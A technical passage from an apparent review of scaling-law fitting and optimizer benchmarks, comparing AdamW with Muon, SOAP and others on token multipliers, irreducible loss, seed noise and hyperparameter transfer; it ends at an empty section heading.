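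Fitted exponents also depend on the choice of formula. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues trained six sizes of model, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. The Chinchilla form gave E = 1.42 ± 0.25 and a data exponent of 0.25 ± 0.08. It fitted the extremes badly because it treats the penalties for limited model size and limited data as independent, whereas extra data helped large models more than small ones. They then tried the form that *Skaling* (2026) proposes, which raises the sum of the two penalties to a further power. This cut the error on the 1.7-billion-parameter models, which they had left out of the fit, from 0.017 to 0.006. It also lowered E to 1.03 and the compute exponent from about 0.13 to 0.084. Exponents from papers that use different formulas are therefore not comparable.

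### Leaving out the irreducible loss

Some researchers avoid estimating E by fitting a plain power law to the whole loss. The slope they measure is then not g but

apparent exponent = g · R/L

where R is the reducible loss and L the total loss. With g = 0.154 and a reducible loss of 0.9 nats out of 2.59, the apparent exponent is 0.054. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines a gap of about this size. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted no irreducible loss, had published a compute exponent of 0.057 in 2020, while the Chinchilla fits imply 0.155 to 0.178. The two groups also counted compute differently. In a simpler comparison, Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six Pythia models, an open family trained on 300 billion tokens each, with and without a floor. Leaving it out changed the exponent in model size by nearly a factor of two and raised the mean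 squared error almost tenfold.

This shortcut also distorts comparisons between recipes. Suppose a new recipe lowers the constant factor by 5 percent and leaves g and E unchanged. Reducible loss is then a smaller share of its total loss, so its apparent exponent is about 3 percent lower than the old recipe's, even though g is the same. The 2017 comparison of optimizers by Hestness and colleagues has this bias because it did not subtract irreducible loss. The two optimizers had nearly equal slopes in total loss. If they also had the same irreducible loss, then Adam, which had the lower loss, had the larger exponent in reducible loss.

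### Separate fits for five optimizers

Volkova and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether these methods can tell optimizers apart. They trained over 250 models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, at 30, 50, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Half of the experiment used models similar to OLMo 2 and the other half used models similar to LLaMA, with different training text for each half.

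They compared AdamW with four matrix-preconditioned optimizers. Shampoo uses running statistics of each weight matrix's gradients to correct for unequal curvatures, and SOAP runs a version of Adam in the coordinates that Shampoo's statistics define. Scion evens out its updates much as Muon does. They tuned every setting on the 50-million-parameter models but retuned only the learning rate for larger models.

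When they fitted the Chinchilla form separately to each optimizer, they got these coefficients:

| Optimizer | Parameter exponent a | Constant B | Data exponent b | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 1084 ± 453 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 2.11 ± 0.03 |
| Shampoo | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 96 ± 973 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.07 |
| SOAP | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 75 ± 83 | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.23 |
| Muon | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 110 ± 80 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 1.90 ± 0.01 |
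| Scion | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 58 ± 28 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 1.80 ± 0.11 |

The fits in the table are too unreliable to show how Muon and AdamW compare at scale. AdamW's fitted data exponent is much better than Muon's, 0.38 against 0.27, which would mean that Muon's advantage shrinks with scale. But Muon's fitted irreducible loss, E, is 0.21 nats lower, which would mean that with enough compute Muon could reach a loss no AdamW run could match. E should not depend on the optimizer, however, and the optimizers with higher parameter exponents also have higher values of E, as they would if errors in the two were offsetting each other. The constants A and B are also very uncertain. The errors for B exceed B itself for Shampoo and SOAP, and AdamW's value for A is 4,966 ± 4,612.

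The true uncertainty is larger than these figures. Volkova and colleagues calculated them by leaving out one run at a time, refitting the formula, and taking the standard deviation of the results. Leaving out one run of 20 or 30 barely changes the data, so the refits stay close together. The jackknife, the standard way to turn this spread into a standard error, multiplies it by the square root of one less than the number of runs. With seven model sizes and four token ratios, that is a factor of about 5. The data exponents of AdamW and Muon then have standard errors of roughly 0.2 and 0.15, both larger than the difference between the two exponents.

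An earlier benchmark, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), also gives Muon a lower data exponent than AdamW, 0.207 against 0.280. But it gives Muon a higher irreducible loss, 1.81 against 1.73, whereas Volkova and colleagues found a lower one. For a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, switching from AdamW's fit to Muon's lowers the size penalty by 0.165 nats and raises the data penalty and the irreducible loss by about 0.075 each, so the total predicted loss falls by only 0.016.

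The same fits predict that Muon will do worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but only by about 0.002 nats. That gap is smaller than the fits' typical errors on their own data, which are 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon. The difference between the fitted compute exponents, 0.100 for AdamW and 0.098 for Muon, is also far too small to be meaningful here.

### Shared exponents

For their law with shared exponents, Volkova and colleagues fitted all five coefficients to AdamW alone and then kept them fixed. For each other optimizer they fitted only its parameter factor r_N and its data factor r_D:

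L = E + A/(r_N · N)^a + B/(r_D · D)^b

| Optimizer | r_N, OLMo type | r_D, OLMo type | r_N, LLaMA type | r_D, LLaMA type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 | 2.08 | 1.02 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 0.95 | 1.99 | 0.95 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| SOAP | 0.95 | 2.57 | 0.98 | 1.75 |

The parameter factors are all close to 1, so in this law a better optimizer mainly has the effect of adding training tokens. Training on one token with Muon is equivalent to training on 2.08 tokens with AdamW for the OLMo-type models, but only 1.41 for the LLaMA-type ones. Muon is also ahead of Scion in the first group but behind it in the second. The groups differ in both architecture and training text, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

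Savings in tokens can also overstate savings in time. When Volkova and colleagues measured running time on their hardware instead of tokens, SOAP's factor of 2.57 on the OLMo-type models fell to 1.44, because each of its steps takes longer.

To test the shared law, they fitted it to models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the losses at 1.5 billion. For every optimizer, its prediction error was less than half that of the separate fit. But the shared law matches the runs it was fitted to less closely than the separate fits do. Muon's fit error is 0.000011 under its own law, compared with 0.00031 for the OLMo-type models and 0.00007 for the LLaMA-type ones under the shared law. If these are mean squared errors in log loss, the shared law's typical error for the OLMo-type models is about 1.8 percent of the loss, or 0.05 nats.

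A formula with fewer free numbers is expected to fit worse but predict better, whether or not the exponents are equal. The test also extrapolated only from 766 million parameters to 1.5 billion, or about four times the compute at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. If Muon's compute exponent were 5 percent larger than AdamW's, its compute multiplier would grow by only about 7 percent over that range. Part of the 1.8 percent misfit might instead come from a difference in exponents. Such a difference would make the errors drift steadily with model size or tokens, but a single total for each optimizer would not show this.

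### The precision that a small difference requires

Suppose two recipes have the same loss at some compute budget, but the new one has a compute exponent of 0.162 instead of 0.154, about 5 percent higher. With ten times the compute, the new recipe's reducible loss is lower by a factor of 10^0.008, or 1.8 percent. The gap is 0.018 nats if 1 nat of reducible loss remains at the larger budget, and less than 0.005 nats if 0.25 remains, as in a run the size of Chinchilla. Yet over a millionfold increase in compute, the same difference in exponents would double the compute multiplier.

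The first obstacle to measuring such a gap is chance, because a run's result depends on its seed, the number that sets the random starting parameters and the order of the data. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats in loss. Showing that a gap between two recipes has grown takes at least four runs, one for each recipe at each of two scales. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty in the growth is twice that of one run, or 0.0054 nats. That is small enough to detect a gap of 0.018 nats but not one of 0.005.

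Other setups are noisier. In Ajroldi and colleagues' experiments, the spread was up to three times larger when the learning rate was too high or the batch too small. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which compares several transformer variants, reports standard deviations of up to 0.016 nats at 58 and 134 million parameters. With noise that large, one run per recipe and scale would not be enough to detect even the 0.018-nat gap.

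Repeating runs with more seeds makes small differences easier to establish. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for nearly every configuration at 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion parameters, whereas few comparisons at this scale repeat their runs. For one optimizer variant, the repeated runs were enough to rule out improvements larger than 0.0046, 0.0023 and 0.0025 nats at the three sizes, respectively.

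Noise in the measured losses makes the fitted exponent uncertain. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), a study of machine translation, simulated this by adding random errors of 2 percent to each loss and refitting the curve. The fitted exponents had a standard deviation of 0.02. If that spread is proportional to the noise, the 0.1 percent noise of a well-tuned language model would give a standard deviation of about 0.001. With careful repetition, seed noise therefore need not prevent researchers from detecting a change of 0.008 in the exponent.

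Tuning errors are harder to deal with because they do not average out. If the new recipe's settings are right for small models but slightly wrong for large ones, its curve flattens as it would with a smaller exponent. In the example, a poor learning rate that raised the largest model's loss by 0.018 nats would cancel the whole 5 percent advantage. Ajroldi and colleagues predicted the best learning rate for their 1.7-billion-parameter models from smaller ones and missed by 28 to 37 percent on average. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws emerge only from fully tuned runs, though they then hold even for very small models. Gundlach and colleagues expect more error in their extrapolations from tuning, the dataset and the choice of irreducible loss than from the fitting procedure.

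Using the same value of E for both recipes avoids much of the ambiguity in comparing them, because an error in E then changes both exponents by nearly the same proportion. In the example with two invented curves, setting E too high by 0.1 raised the exponent from 0.154 to 0.167. The same error raises an exponent of 0.162 to about 0.176, so the new recipe's exponent still appears about 5 percent larger. Separate fits lose this benefit because the error in E can differ between recipes. A joint fit with one value of E and separate exponents would test for a difference that the shared law of Volkova and colleagues rules out in advance.

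### Ceilings and efficiency in reinforcement learning

Similar problems arise in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic checker rewards correct answers. Researchers measure success there by the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct. Since it cannot exceed 1, they often fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used

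pass rate = P₀ + (P − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

P₀ is the pass rate at the start and P is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and s is the steepness of the curve. At high compute the gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−s), so the ceiling corresponds to the irreducible loss and s to a scaling exponent. The curve follows one model through one long run, unlike a pretraining ladder.

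Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training choices, mostly on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. Computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a different loss function, larger batches and longer answers also raised it. Other choices, such as how they averaged and normalized the training signal, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Longer answers slowed early progress but led to a higher pass rate in the end, so a short experiment would have wrongly favoured shorter answers.

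Which group a choice falls into depends on the rest of the recipe. After combining the best options, Khatri and colleagues reversed them one at a time. Most reversals, including the one for numerical precision, now left the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model nearly unchanged. Returning to the older loss function mainly reduced the steepness, from 2.01 to 1.77. To compare steepness, they gave all the runs the same ceiling, which removes the kind of trade-off that a common E removes in pretraining. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

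Their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, shows how much the choice of curve matters. A sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, close to where the pass rate levelled off. A power law fitted to the same points gave a ceiling of 1.0, and leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered this to 0.74.

Fitting a sigmoid also requires data from late in training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that the ceiling cannot be estimated reliably from runs that stop before they begin to level off, so it fits only the local slope. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fit the early measurements about equally well, and the better predictor of later results varied between runs and benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, the fitted ceiling was 1.0 for training on mathematics alone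 and 0.904 for training on mathematics and code. But 1.0 was the highest value the fit allowed, and the midpoint of that curve lay near the end of the data, so the difference is weak evidence that training on mathematics alone has a higher ceiling.

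## Benchmarks in which the speedup of new optimizers shrinks as models grow

In most optimizer comparisons, researchers train models of several sizes with AdamW and with a newer optimizer, then report the token multiplier at each size instead of fitting exponents. A multiplier that falls as models grow suggests that the new optimizer's curve is shallower than AdamW's. The first large tests of Muon and SOAP found multipliers of about 1.7 to 2. A later benchmark with more thorough tuning found at most 1.4, and only 1.1 for its largest models.

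### How Muon and SOAP work

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates a weight matrix by first multiplying its running sum of past gradients by 0.95 and adding the new gradient. It then orthogonalizes this sum, which means keeping its principal directions but making them equally strong. If the sum's singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, the target is UVᵀ, whose singular values are all 1. Finally, Muon multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights.

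Computing an exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it with Newton-Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplications. It divides the sum by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats this update five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each round leaves the directions U and V unchanged and replaces every singular value x with 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. Over five rounds, a singular value of 0.01 becomes 0.034, 0.118, 0.400, 1.093 and 0.70. A value of 0.5 ends at 0.77, so two directions that differed in strength by a factor of 50 now differ by about 10 percent. Muon applies this rule only to the matrices inside the transformer's layers, and AdamW updates the remaining parameters, such as the word embeddings.

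*SOAP* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) combines Shampoo with Adam. For each gradient matrix G, it keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, which record how the gradient's rows and columns vary together. The eigenvectors of these averages define new coordinate axes. At each step SOAP rotates the gradient into those axes, applies Adam's rule there, and rotates the update back. It recomputes the axes only every ten steps or so because doing so takes a lot of computation. In the quadratic model, the rotation is meant to align the axes of the bowl with the coordinates Adam rescales. On models of 360 and 660 million parameters with large batches, SOAP needed over 40 percent fewer steps than AdamW, a token multiplier of about 1.7, and over 35 percent less time.

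Token multipliers leave out the memory and time that the optimizer itself uses. For a square weight matrix, AdamW stores two numbers per weight, Muon one and SOAP six. Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, timed runs with equal numbers of steps on a 760-million-parameter model. Muon took 1.15 times as long as AdamW, and SOAP took 2.31 times as long. SOAP ended with the lowest loss but needed 2.15 times AdamW's total running time to match AdamW's final loss. The slowdown is smaller with large batches, where each optimizer step covers more tokens. Developers of recent models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 have accepted Muon's extra computation per step, as *Gram Newton-Schulz* notes.

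### The claim of a twofold saving

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, reported that Muon needs about 52 percent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. In their first attempts to scale Muon up, its lead over AdamW faded with larger models and more tokens. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal number, Muon started faster, but some of the model's weights kept growing. Adding weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, restored the lead.

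Liu and colleagues also corrected the size of the updates. When Muon orthogonalizes a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical entry of the result is 1/√max(A, B), so larger matrices receive smaller updates. They multiplied each update by 0.2 · √max(A, B), which makes the typical entry 0.2 at every matrix size, similar to AdamW's. Without these two corrections, Muon's advantage could shrink with scale in a way that looks like a worse exponent.

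With both corrections in place, they trained five models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters on about 22 to 26 tokens per parameter. They searched a grid of settings for AdamW and reused the best ones for Muon. The fitted laws have no irreducible loss, and C is in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP (a petaFLOP per second for a day):

AdamW: L = 2.608 · C^(−0.054)

Muon: L = 2.506 · C^(−0.052)

Muon has a lower constant than AdamW but also a smaller exponent. To match Muon's loss, AdamW needs 2.09 · C^(−0.037) times as much compute, a multiplier that falls from 2.2 for the smallest model to 2.0 for the largest. If these fits held at larger scales, the two curves would meet at around 4 × 10^28 FLOP.

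That decline is probably an artifact of leaving out the irreducible loss, which lowers the apparent exponent more for the recipe with the lower loss. The published Chinchilla values of E and g reproduce AdamW's apparent exponent of 0.054 at C = 1. If Muon then had a multiplier of exactly 2 at every scale, its apparent exponent would be about 0.050, which is below the reported 0.052. The laws are therefore compatible with a constant-factor gain or even a slightly better exponent for Muon, and the exponents are rounded too coarsely, to three decimals, to distinguish these cases.

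Liu and colleagues also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model with each optimizer. Excluding embeddings, it had 15 billion parameters, with 2.2 billion active for each token. After 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, the Muon version scored higher on 10 of 11 benchmarks. The clearest gain was on HumanEval, a programming test, where it scored 37.2 against 29.3. But they compared the models partway through training, before the learning rate had fallen to its final level, and did not convert the scores into a compute multiplier.

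### A benchmark that tunes each optimizer separately

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, by Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang, tests whether such gains remain when the baseline is stronger. It first appeared in September 2025 and was revised in October 2026. It compares eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, using 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data.

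Many earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe, which used a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters by changing only the learning rate. A poorly tuned baseline could therefore account for all of a claimed twofold speedup. Liu and colleagues did tune AdamW, so this criticism applies less directly to them. Still, they used a learning rate of 0.00095 for a model with 399 million parameters, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.008 was best for AdamW in an example with 300 million. The two groups used different model shapes, data and batch sizes, so the gap does not prove that Liu's baseline was weak.

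Sharing settings between optimizers can be unfair too. Lion, an optimizer that uses only the signs of averaged gradients, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately, in three phases:

1. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeated the process until nothing helped. They did this for the three smaller models at a Chinchilla ratio of 1 and for the smallest model at ratios of 2, 4 and 8.
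2. They identified the settings whose best values change with scale and retuned only those for the 300- and 520-million-parameter models at ratios of 2, 4 and 8. AdamW had four such settings (learning rate, warmup length, weight decay and batch size), and Muon had only the learning rate.
3. They fitted a formula to the best values from these 12 combinations of model size and ratio, and used it to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

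To check the predictions, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and a ratio of 1. The predicted settings came within 0.003 nats of the best result. They did not repeat this check for Muon, so an error in Muon's predicted learning rate could have gone unnoticed.

For each model size, AdamW's loss was fitted as a constant plus a power of the number of tokens. The token multiplier is the number of tokens at which this curve reaches the other optimizer's loss, divided by the number that optimizer used. For example, at 300 million parameters and a ratio of 1, AdamW ended at 3.263 nats and Muon at 3.224, a gap of 0.039. In the law later fitted to AdamW at all sizes, the data penalty at this point is 0.500 nats. Reducing it to 0.461 to match Muon would take (0.500/0.461)^(1/0.2804), or about 1.3, times as many tokens. The baseline's tuning also matters, since a longer warmup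 and a smaller batch had already lowered AdamW's loss by 0.035 nats in this example, almost as much as the switch to Muon.

### The shrinking speedup

No optimizer reached a multiplier of 2. Optimizers that rescale each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2. Matrix-preconditioned optimizers reached about 1.3 on models up to 520 million parameters, with a peak of 1.4 on the smallest model. At 1.2 billion parameters and a ratio of 8, Muon and SOAP reached only about 1.1, and NAdamW, a version of AdamW with Nesterov's form of momentum, did about as well. The average score on ten benchmarks was 66.98 for Muon and 67.15 for AdamW, so Muon's lower loss had no visible effect on the models' abilities.

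The next table shows how the speedup declines at a fixed Chinchilla ratio of 1. AdamW's losses come from its fitted law. Muon's losses are measured for the three smaller models, and its loss for the largest model comes from its own fitted law. The last column uses the calculation from the example above.

| Parameters | AdamW loss | Muon loss | Token multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.527 | 3.464 | 1.46 |
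| 300 million | 3.261 | 3.224 | 1.32 |
| 520 million | 3.099 | 3.073 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.901 | 2.885 | 1.18 |

The multipliers of Muon, SOAP and Kron (another matrix-preconditioned optimizer) shrank as models grew, but at a fixed model size they increased with the number of tokens. A constant parameter factor above 1 would produce this increase without any change in exponents, but the parameter factors that Volkova and colleagues fitted were all close to 1.

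The best optimizer also changed with the ratio. Muon led at ratios from 1 to 4, while SOAP and Kron moved ahead at 8, though the differences at 8 are too small to establish a change of leader. On the smallest model, Muon led SOAP by 0.023 nats at a ratio of 1, and the two were tied at 3.240 nats at a ratio of 8. On the 520-million-parameter model, SOAP finished ahead by 0.001 nats. Muon's early lead does disappear in longer runs. At a ratio of 16, SOAP beat Muon on both models tested, with 130 and 300 million parameters. Wen and colleagues suspect that SOAP and Kron benefit from keeping running statistics of squared gradients, which Muon lacks.

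### Extrapolating the decline

Suppose the multiplier r follows a power law in model size through the two headline values, 1.4 at 0.13 billion parameters and 1.1 at 1.2 billion:

r = 1.4 · (N / 0.13 billion)^(−0.109)

The speedup falls to 1.0 at about 2.9 billion parameters. At 7 billion it is 0.91, which would mean AdamW needs 9 percent fewer tokens than the new optimizer.

Such a decline would be more serious than a small constant gain, since a constant factor of 1.1 would still save about 9 percent of the compute in the largest run. If the multiplier keeps falling as a power of model size, loss falls more slowly with model size under the new optimizer than under AdamW. At a fixed Chinchilla ratio, compute grows as the square of model size, so the multiplier would fall as C^(−0.054). By the formula for M(C), the new optimizer's compute exponent g would then be about 5 percent lower than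 AdamW's, for example 0.146 instead of 0.154. Past the crossing point, the new optimizer would waste a growing share of compute.

Wen and colleagues' separate fits predict that Muon will be very slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters and a ratio of 1. This gap is within the fits' errors, and Muon's fitted parameter exponent is higher than AdamW's (0.186 against 0.156), so the fits do not suggest that Muon has a worse exponent in model size.

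The two headline values are also too imprecise to locate a crossing. Under AdamW's fitted law, using 10 percent more tokens at 1.2 billion parameters and a ratio of 8 lowers the loss by only about 0.005 nats. The multiplier of 1.1 therefore depends on a gap less than twice the variation between seeds that Ajroldi and colleagues measured on a small model. An error of 0.0024 nats would change the multiplier to about 1.05 or 1.15 and move the crossing to 1.7 or 5.8 billion parameters. The fitted laws for AdamW and Muon imply a multiplier of 1.24 for this case, which differs from the 1.1 estimate by only 0.006 nats of loss.

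Two points also cannot determine the shape of the curve. A power law through the first and last rows of the table reaches 1.0 at about 7 billion parameters. If instead the multiplier's excess over 1 falls as a power law, the curve through the same two rows still gives 1.09 at that size and never reaches 1.0. This second curve misses the two middle rows by about 0.01, and the first misses them by about 0.03. Errors of a few percent in the multipliers are enough to explain either mismatch, so the data cannot rule out either curve. If the second is right, the new optimizer's gain shrinks but never becomes a loss, and the two optimizers have the same exponent in the limit of large models.

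Larger runs show no sign of AdamW overtaking Muon near 3 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) finds that Muon matches or beats AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters (8 billion active), trained with up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

### A second benchmark with a different ranking

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models and reached a different ranking. They tested ordinary transformers with 124 to 720 million parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 520 million. AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower running average of gradients to AdamW, came first in most settings. MARS, which reduces noise by correcting each gradient using its change since the previous step, came second at 720 million parameters. Muon with weight decay was consistently good but did not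 lead at that size. Muon without weight decay fell further behind as models grew, as Liu and colleagues had also seen.

The two benchmarks also differ on how SOAP responds to more data. In Semenov and colleagues' 720-million-parameter runs, SOAP beat AdamW up to the compute-optimal number of tokens, but AdamW had overtaken it by the time training reached about three times that number. Wen and colleagues found that SOAP's advantage grew with data. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because Semenov and colleagues usually tuned each optimizer near the compute-optimal length and kept those settings for longer runs. When they retuned the 124-million-parameter models for a run eight times as long, SOAP and Muon closed some of their gap to AdEMAMix. SOAP beat AdEMAMix in the longest run of the mixture-of-experts model.

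SOAP's original advantage also depended on the baseline. Semenov and colleagues compared it with AdamW at 583 million parameters and a batch of 2 million tokens, close to one of the original setups. SOAP won under settings like those in the original code. They then used a larger weight decay, decayed the learning rate to 1 percent of its peak instead of 10 percent, and removed an extra term from the loss. With these changes, AdamW won, even at the compute-optimal training length.

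Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Their batches all had at least 400,000 tokens, while the most thoroughly tuned runs of Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 16,000 or 131,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, so methods that average or correct gradients should help most there. With large batches, noise matters less and unequal curvatures matter more, which favours matrix preconditioning.

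The batch-size explanation fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. In the runs by Semenov and colleagues, MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as batches grew, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Muon with weight decay was the best optimizer in the shortest run with the smallest batches. Batch size also cannot explain why AdEMAMix and MARS still led at 720 million parameters, where the batch was 1 million tokens. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so their results do not show whether it would have lost to Muon in their setup.

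For the larger models, Wen and colleagues point to learning rates instead. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, mostly carried over from smaller models, whereas Wen and colleagues generally found 0.004 to 0.008 best in their own 520-million-parameter runs. Wen and colleagues also tuned Muon's learning rate for the embeddings separately from its rate for the weight matrices. Other researchers have since raised a similar objection to their 1.2-billion-parameter results, arguing that the speedup shrank because the settings did not scale correctly with model size.

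## Whether the shrinking speedup comes from how hyperparameters are scaled

A thorough search for the best settings is practical only on small models. For larger models, researchers rely on a rule that predicts the settings from model size. If the rule suits AdamW better than Muon, Muon's measured advantage will shrink as models grow, even if its advantage with the best settings is the same at every size. Qiu, Chen and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the disagreement between earlier comparisons. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), they used rules derived separately for each optimizer and found that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a speedup of about 1.4 times in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

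### How a tuning error tilts the curve

Near the best learning rate, the loss rises roughly with the square of the error in the rate's logarithm, so a rate that is off by a factor of four raises the loss about four times as much as one that is off by a factor of two. Suppose the best rate for a new optimizer is proportional to 1/width, where width is the length of the vector passed between layers. An experimenter who keeps the rate that was best at a width of 512 will then use twice the best rate at a width of 1,024 and three times the best rate at 1,536.

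The table illustrates this with an invented optimizer whose true token multiplier is 1.4 at every size. The example assumes that a factor-of-two error raises the loss by 0.005 nats. The data penalties come from the law that *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* fitted to AdamW.

| Parameters | Width | Cost of the wrong rate (nats) | Measured token multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
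| 130 million | 512 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 520 million | 1,024 | 0.005 | 1.34 |
| 1.2 billion | 1,536 | 0.013 | 1.21 |
| 7 billion | 3,700 | 0.041 | 0.70 |

The error adds more loss as models grow, while the loss reduction that a multiplier of 1.4 represents shrinks from 0.057 nats for the smallest model to 0.019 for the largest. An experimenter who saw only the last column would conclude that the optimizer has a worse scaling exponent than AdamW. Settings that are wrong for the small models instead make the curve look too steep.

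### An earlier case

Errors of this kind once separated two famous scaling laws. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.88, while the Chinchilla work put the exponent at about 0.5. (These exponents describe the best model size, not the loss.) Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older law with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then corrected its procedure one step at a time. On one of their two datasets the exponent changed as follows:

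| Procedure | Exponent of best model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.835 |
| Counting the compute of the final layer | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.602 |
| Learning rate decay matched to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 |

Warmup is the early phase in which the learning rate rises to its peak. The 2020 setup used the same warmup for every model, and for the smallest models it lasted longer than the best training run. The batch size was also too large for these models, so they trained for only a few hundred steps. In the last row, Porian and colleagues chose the learning rate, the batch size and one of AdamW's averaging constants separately for each model size.

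Shortening the warmup and tuning the settings also made the loss curve shallower, because each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest compute budgets but barely changed it at the largest. Leaving the final layer out of the compute count affected the slope too, because it understated compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest. The recipe and counting errors almost cancelled in the plot of loss against compute, where the uncorrected curve nearly matched the fully corrected one, so a smooth curve doesn't guarantee that the settings behind it were right.

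### Rules for carrying settings across sizes

The best-known rule for choosing hyperparameters at a new width is the maximal update parameterization, or muP, which Greg Yang and colleagues developed. It is meant to make one training step change every layer's output by about the same amount at every width. The learning rate that achieves this depends on the optimizer.

In a square weight matrix of width d whose inputs are all of size about 1, AdamW changes each weight by about the learning rate η. Each output sums d of these changes, each multiplied by an input, and the terms mostly have the same sign because the update was computed from similar inputs. The output therefore changes by about ηd, so η has to fall as 1/d to keep this change the same size as the matrix grows. Muon instead sets each nonzero singular value of its update to 1 before multiplying by η. The gradient from a single example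 has only one nonzero singular value, so an input vector of length √d produces a change of length η√d, or about η for each of the d outputs. Muon's learning rate should therefore stay the same as a square matrix grows. For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, it should be proportional to √(d_out/d_in).

Qiu and colleagues derived such rules for several other optimizers. SOAP's learning rate falls as 1/d_in if each matrix is divided into blocks of fixed size. Shampoo follows AdamW's rule if its updates are rescaled to the size of Adam's, a common technique called grafting. Without the blocks, the best learning rates for SOAP and grafted Shampoo kept drifting as models widened. The theory assumes that the gradient has only a few directions however wide the matrix is, but in real training with large batches it has many.

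muP does not cover every setting. Practitioners have carried settings from a model of 40 million parameters to one of 6.7 billion, but *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) notes that batch size and training length are not guaranteed to transfer. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds that the best peak learning rate carries over from one width to another but falls when training runs for more steps.

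Weight decay also needs a scaling rule. At each step it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. The product ηλ, called the independent weight decay, is the share of each weight that a step removes. Qiu and colleagues found that the best value of ηλ falls roughly as 1/width for all the optimizers they tested. AdamW's η already falls as 1/width, so its λ can stay at a customary value such as 0.1, but Muon's η stays constant, so its λ has to fall instead. Keeping λ fixed for Muon, as is customary with AdamW, therefore makes its weight decay increasingly excessive as width grows.

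### A speedup that holds at 1.4

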